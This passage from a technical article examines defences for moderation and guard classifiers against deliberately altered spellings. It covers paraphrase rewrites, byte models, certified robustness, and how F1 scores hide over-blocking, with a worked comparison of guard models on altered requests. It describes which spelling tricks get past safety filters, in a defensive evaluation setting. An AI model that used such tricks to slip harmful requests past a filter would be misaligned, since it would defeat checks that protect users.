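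The argument holds only if the rewrites keep the meaning and the classifiers are good at judging them. For misspellings, the first condition depends on whether the language model recognises the word. If it takes "idio" for "idiom", all five rewrites will probably be about idioms, and averaging them won't help. Language models can also soften rude text when they rephrase it. However, this defence also deals with paraphrase, which no spell checker can do.

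The defence also takes a lot of computation. With five rewrites and three classifiers, each message requires one language model run to produce the rewrites and then 18 classifications, since the classifiers also check the original. That may be acceptable for a few doubtful posts, but hardly for every line of chat in a game.

### Character and byte models

A model that reads characters or bytes needs no separate repair step. In the byte-based transformer that Lees and colleagues described for Perspective in 2022, each position in the text gets the representation

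x̂ᵢ = p₁ᵢx₁ᵢ + p₂ᵢx₂ᵢ + p₃ᵢx₃ᵢ + p₄ᵢx₄ᵢ,

where x₁ᵢ stands for the single byte at position i, x₂ᵢ for the average of the two-byte block around it, and so on up to four bytes. The weights p add up to 1, and the model computes them from the blocks themselves. It then merges neighbouring positions to shorten the sequence before the main transformer layers.

A misspelling changes some of these blocks more than others. In blocks of two, "idiot" divides into *id*, *io* and *t*. Adding a second *i* at the front changes the blocks to *ii*, *di* and *ot*, so none of the original blocks remain, although every original letter is still there as a single byte. The model can then put more weight on single bytes, but it has to learn this from examples.

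The results of Kurita and colleagues support the view that character-level input is not enough by itself. ELMo, an older language model that builds each word's representation from its characters, lost 36% of its recall on their altered Wikipedia comments, about as much as BERT. Their own network, which also uses characters but was trained on damaged words, lost 33%.

Few later trials seem to isolate the effect of using bytes in moderation. Perspective still lost 14 points of recall on NoisyHate in 2022, but Ye and colleagues don't say whether they tested the new model. A fair trial would train a byte model and a word-piece model on the same comments and compare them on the same paired texts. *Baszta* makes part of a related comparison. On the 520 unaltered requests, a simple logistic regression that used words and runs of three to five characters had a macro F1 of 0.462, only 3.4 points below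 the transformer. The developers give no score for it on the altered requests, where the character runs might have helped.

Byte models also need more compute for some scripts than for others. In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Bangla character three, so the model's input is up to three times as long for a Bangla message as for an English one with the same number of characters.

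### Certified robustness

All of these defences can be tested only on the spellings that someone thought to try. A certificate is a mathematical proof that covers every spelling in a defined set. If S(x) contains all the permitted versions of a text *x*, the classifier *F* is certified on *x* when

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in S(x).

The certificate doesn't cover versions outside the set. It also doesn't guarantee that the label is right, since a classifier that labelled every text harmless would satisfy the condition.

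The easiest way to get a certificate is to normalise the text. If a rule turns every look-alike version of "idiot" into the same string, the classifier must give them all the same answer. But the rule also merges texts that should stay distinct. For example, a certificate against repeated letters has to cover "good" as a stretched version of "god", so the classifier must treat the two words alike.

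Another method is to calculate the lowest score that any permitted version could have. Take the character model from the earlier example, with a constant of −3, 0.4 for "you" and a total of 4 for "idiot", divided equally among its five trigrams. Let "stupid" also contribute 4, divided among six trigrams, and let no trigram have a negative weight. One replaced letter destroys at most three trigrams in a word. If someone replaces a letter in every word of "you stupid idiot", the worst case is

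z = −3 + 0 + (3 × 4/6) + (2 × 0.8) = 0.6,

which gives a score of 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier will catch the message however the writer chooses the letters. There are about 1.4 million such spellings, and one line of arithmetic covers them all. The same calculation for "you are an idiot" gives a worst case of −1.4 and a score of 0.20, so there is no certificate for that message.

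In a neural network, this calculation passes through many layers, and the range of possible values usually widens at each one, until the lowest possible score is too low to prove anything. Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but this tends to reduce its accuracy on normal text.

A third approach works with any classifier. The program makes many copies of the message, blanks out a random selection of characters in each, and takes a majority vote. If a writer replaces one character, the copies in which that character is blank stay exactly the same. If each copy keeps a share *k* of the characters, the replacement can therefore affect only a share *k* of the copies. The vote is safe when

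p − k > 1/2,

where *p* is the share of copies that the classifier labels harmful. Since *p* can't exceed 1, *k* must be below one half. To prove anything about a single replaced character, the classifier must recognise the insult with more than half of the characters missing. "You are an idiot" has 16 characters including spaces, and few people could identify the insult from seven of them. (The program must also make enough copies to estimate *p* reliably, which multiplies the cost of each message.)

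Robustness certificates are easiest to get for long messages with several insults and for narrow sets of changes. But abuse is often short, and people who write it don't limit themselves to the changes a certificate covers. Published certificates seem rare for moderation classifiers in use. A developer who offers one should state the set of changes it covers, the share of harmful texts to which it applies, and the classifier's false positive rate.

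### How F1 can hide over-blocking

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe a guard model with 600 million parameters for Russian and English. They trained it on texts with eight kinds of altered spelling, applied to harmful and harmless examples alike. By their own figures, it copes well with altered Russian requests, with an F1 of 0.85 compared with 0.88 in normal spelling. The error rates look quite different:

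| Model | Requests | F1 | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Normal | 0.88 | 2% | 5% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Altered | 0.85 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Normal | 0.80 | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Altered | 0.89 | 5% | 15% |
| SingGuard-2B | Normal | 0.87 | 1% | 12% |
| SingGuard-2B | Altered | 0.84 | 4% | 24% |

Changing the spelling of harmless requests raised the share that HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged from 1.6% to 13.2%, yet its F1 fell by only three points. The F1 of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B rose by nine points, although it flagged more harmless requests and missed more harmful ones.

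The F1 scores are explained by the different mixes of harmless and harmful requests in the two sets. The altered set has 3,599 harmless and 2,756 harmful requests, or about 1.3 to one. The published rates imply that the normal set has 12 or 13 harmless requests for each harmful one. F1 depends on the number of false positives relative to the number of harmful texts, so even a small false positive rate lowers F1 a lot in the normal set, while a large one lowers it only a little in the altered set. With the normal set's mix, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's F1 on the altered set would be about 0.5. The error rates are therefore comparable between the sets, but the two F1 scores in the developers' table are not.

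HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed fewer altered harmful requests than the other two models. Whether missing 13% of them instead of 15% justifies a false positive rate of 13% instead of 5% depends on what the operator does with flagged requests. Oblakov and colleagues wrote these test sets and used them to make decisions during development, which probably favours their model. Nobody outside the team has repeated the comparison.

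The false positive rate was highest, at 26.2%, for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. This usually happens by accident, when Russian speakers forget to switch from the English layout and type, for example, "ghbdtn" instead of *привет* ("hello"). Each key always gives the same wrong letter, so a normaliser could convert the text back, but the released model doesn't include one.

Choosing thresholds on unbalanced data can hide over-blocking. The developers of *Baszta* set the classifier's thresholds on part of a set of 520 harmful requests, 505 of which concern crime. With these thresholds, the micro F1, which pools the decisions for all five categories, was 0.932 on the full set, but the classifier also labelled every safe text in a separate test as crime. After the developers reset the thresholds on balanced data, it flagged 5.5% of safe texts, and the macro F1 on the harmful requests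 fell from 0.700 to 0.496. The experiment with the normaliser starts from that lower figure, so it uses settings that an operator could accept.

### Who bears the false positives

False positives harm the people whose messages are removed. If a defence makes a classifier more likely to flag unusual spelling, these will mostly be people who often write that way. Suppose two people send only harmless messages, one with altered spelling in 5% of them and the other in 40%. With HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false positive rates of 1.6% for normal text and 13.2% for altered text, the filter would wrongly flag 2.2% of the first person's messages and 6.2% of the second's. The 13.2% rate comes from deliberately altered requests. Ordinary typos would probably raise the false positive rate less, but the gap between the two people would remain.

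Young children and people learning a language misspell words because they don't yet know the spelling. A child on a gaming platform whose messages are repeatedly replaced with number signs may not know what was wrong with them. People writing in dialect may be spelling correctly for that dialect, but a spell checker will change their words to standard ones that mean something else. Hartmann and colleagues already found harmless dialect among the false positives of commercial services.

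Both classifiers and defences can mishandle ordinary text because of the script it is written in. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged many more safe Bangla requests when they were written in Latin letters than in Bangla script. A rule that replaces Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters helps with disguised Polish or English words, but it would damage nearly every word of a Ukrainian message. An operator can avoid this by applying the rule only to words that combine Cyrillic and Latin letters, which ordinary Ukrainian words don't.

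The errors a defence introduces come on top of those the classifier already makes on normally spelled text. On the Polish HateCheck, with normal spelling and no normaliser, the classifier in *Baszta* wrongly flagged 43% of positive statements about protected groups and 39% to 52% of sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it. Someone from such a group who writes in a second language could encounter both kinds of error in the same message.

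A false positive does more harm when it blocks a message than when it sends the message to a moderator. Blocking stops the conversation at once, while review causes a delay and takes a few seconds of someone's time. An operator could therefore use the original text for automatic blocking and the normalised text only to choose messages for review. If the filter then changed a student's "idio" to "idiot", the student's question would be held for a moderator to read instead of being blocked.
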